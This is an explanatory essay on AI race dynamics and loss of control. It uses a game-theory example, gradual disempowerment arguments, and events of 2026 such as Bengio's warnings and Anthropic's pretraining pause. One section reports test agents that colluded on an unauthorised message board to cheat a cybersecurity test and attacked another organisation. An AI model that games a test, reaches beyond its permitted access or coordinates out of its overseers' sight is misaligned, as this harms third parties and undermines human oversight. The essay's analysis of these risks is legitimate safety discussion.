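An invented example shows how competition can leave developers able to influence an outcome but not steer it. Two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down for safety or race. A higher number means a better result for that developer.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

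If A expects B to slow down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Racing is 1 point better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down.

Their choices fully determine this outcome. If both had chosen differently, it would have been different, so influence holds. But neither developer alone can bring about the outcome both prefer, and one that tries ends up with 1, the worst result in the table.

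Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that races. Racing alone is then worth 2, less than the 3 from slowing down together. Racing when the rival also races is worth 0, less than the 1 from slowing down. Both developers therefore slow down and get 3, and neither pays the penalty. Their preferences haven't changed, but the regulator has given them a way to act on those preferences.

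Game theorists call the version without the penalty a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the real companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many people inside those companies describe their position similarly. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They said the world lacks the tools for slowing down together and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

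The 2025 Report similarly says that competitive pressure may lead companies to put less time and money into managing risks than they otherwise would. It adds that governments may also do less if they see a trade-off between reducing risk and competing with other countries. This is a problem for the example, because governments are the obvious candidates to enforce the penalty. If they are competing with each other, somebody would have to change their incentives too.

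The penalty also has to be believable. A developer gains 1 by racing, so any penalty above 1 is enough if it is certain. But if the regulator catches racers only some of the time, and developers care about their average result, a penalty of 2 works only if the regulator catches them more than half the time. The 2025 Report notes that companies share limited information about their systems, especially before release, partly for reasons of commercial secrecy and safety. A regulator who cannot see what a company is training will not catch it often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made a related point about a possible global pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that all the leading developers would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed.

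The numbers in the table are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5, because a rushed system could also harm the company that built it. A developer that expects its rival to slow down would then prefer to slow down as well (3 against 2.5), while one that expects its rival to race would still race. No penalty is needed in this version, but each developer has to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will slow down. It is a major open question whether the real race is closer to this version or to the original table, since trust and good monitoring would solve only this one.

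Competition may also reward caution to some extent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits choose the company with the more responsible practices, and its rivals then copy those practices. In the example, slowing down would be the better choice if the reputation it earned were worth more than 1 point. Amodei is not a neutral source, and he accepts that commercial competition also produces a race to the bottom.

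### Losing control without deciding to

The two developers in the example each make one clear decision, but another objection is that people could lose control of AI without anyone deciding to give it up. The 2026 Report calls one form of this "passive loss of control", in which people come to rely on AI systems so much that human oversight is no longer meaningful, even though the systems do not seize power or resist their operators.

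Imagine a bank that lets an AI system approve its loans because the system is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Its competitors follow. After some years the banks have lost the staff who could have checked the decisions, and regulators use AI themselves to keep up with the volume. Somebody chose each step, probably for sensible reasons, but nobody chose to make lending this dependent on AI.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object. The effects can also reinforce each other, for example if companies that depend little on human workers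 use their wealth to influence laws. None of this requires a sudden jump in capability or an AI system with hostile goals.

One could reply that a gradual process leaves time to notice it and respond. People would still have votes and legal rights, and they could pass laws that keep humans in important roles. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI would also be weakening voting, law and public debate. How convincing this is depends on how fast the change happens and whether people see the problem while they still have the power to respond. They are also predicting a long chain of social changes, for which there is little direct evidence so far.

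Failing to stop the process is in a sense a choice too, and different decisions along the way would have led somewhere else, so someone could defend the line on that basis. But if everything people do or fail to do counts as a choice, the line would be true even of a future in which nobody has any control left, which makes it impossible to refute but not very reassuring.

### What happened in 2026

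In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated in August. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated computing environment, used an unauthorised message board and worked together for days on ways to cheat in a cybersecurity test.

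The incident is mostly evidence about steering. OpenAI wanted the agents to take a test, but they attacked another organisation. People still made decisions at every stage, from training the agents to setting up the test, and tighter isolation or closer monitoring might well have prevented the attack. The incident was also not a loss of control in the 2025 Report's full sense, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. People could still respond to it, and Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it forced the company to pause its model training.

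How much outsiders learned about the attack also depended on OpenAI. The investigators worked on its premises for six days in total, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI could redact the text, but the investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

In September, headlines reported Bengio saying that humanity was "losing control" of AI. The words come from an interview with the news agency AFP that ran in outlets including RTL Today (*'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). AFP presents this as Bengio's own view, but in the sentence it quotes, he says there is a reason why companies "are saying this is going too fast, that we're losing control", so the phrase describes what the companies say. The French version, in Le Nouvelliste's *IA : "on perd le contrôle"* (2026),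 can be read either way. Bengio evidently takes the warning seriously in both versions.

If he does believe it, he had doubts about steering AI, but he had not given up on it. He told AFP that people could still help to bring the world closer to democratic values. A week later, on 23 September, he came close to restating the line in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He said the race between AI companies "is not a law of nature" but "the product of choices" that the companies make. The summary of the speech on his website adds that today's choices about AI "will shape generations to come". These are Bengio's opinions about people's influence, and they add no new evidence for it.

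In his speech, Bengio said that the companies claim they would slow down if they could. He replied, "They can", but added that "we shouldn't count on it". He wanted governments to require licences and liability insurance for the most advanced AI, and developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe before they train or deploy it. In the two-developer example, this would mean that each developer is free to slow down but probably won't, so somebody should change the incentives. He also complained that a small group in a handful of countries makes the decisions about AI, so the "people" whose choices determine its future may be very few.

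Two months later, Anthropic did slow down a little. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he wrote that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

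The delay counts against the strictest kind of determinism, because a leading company chose to wait despite competition. But it probably won't postpone dangerous AI by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of its length, largely because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe when those capabilities would have arrived without the delay.

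Anthropic will also have got some of what it wanted if the extra weeks make its next model safer or harder to steal, even if they postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The delay is therefore modest evidence that a company's choices can influence AI's future, but it suggests that one company can steer its own models only to some extent and can do very little about the pace of the whole field.

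Restricting how companies use their new models might do more. Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Both delays are much longer than 2 or 3 days, though Gould and Bostock point out that they fall well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September.

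Whether that is enough depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together. At the September Security Council session where Bengio spoke, China called for shared global governance of AI and the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).
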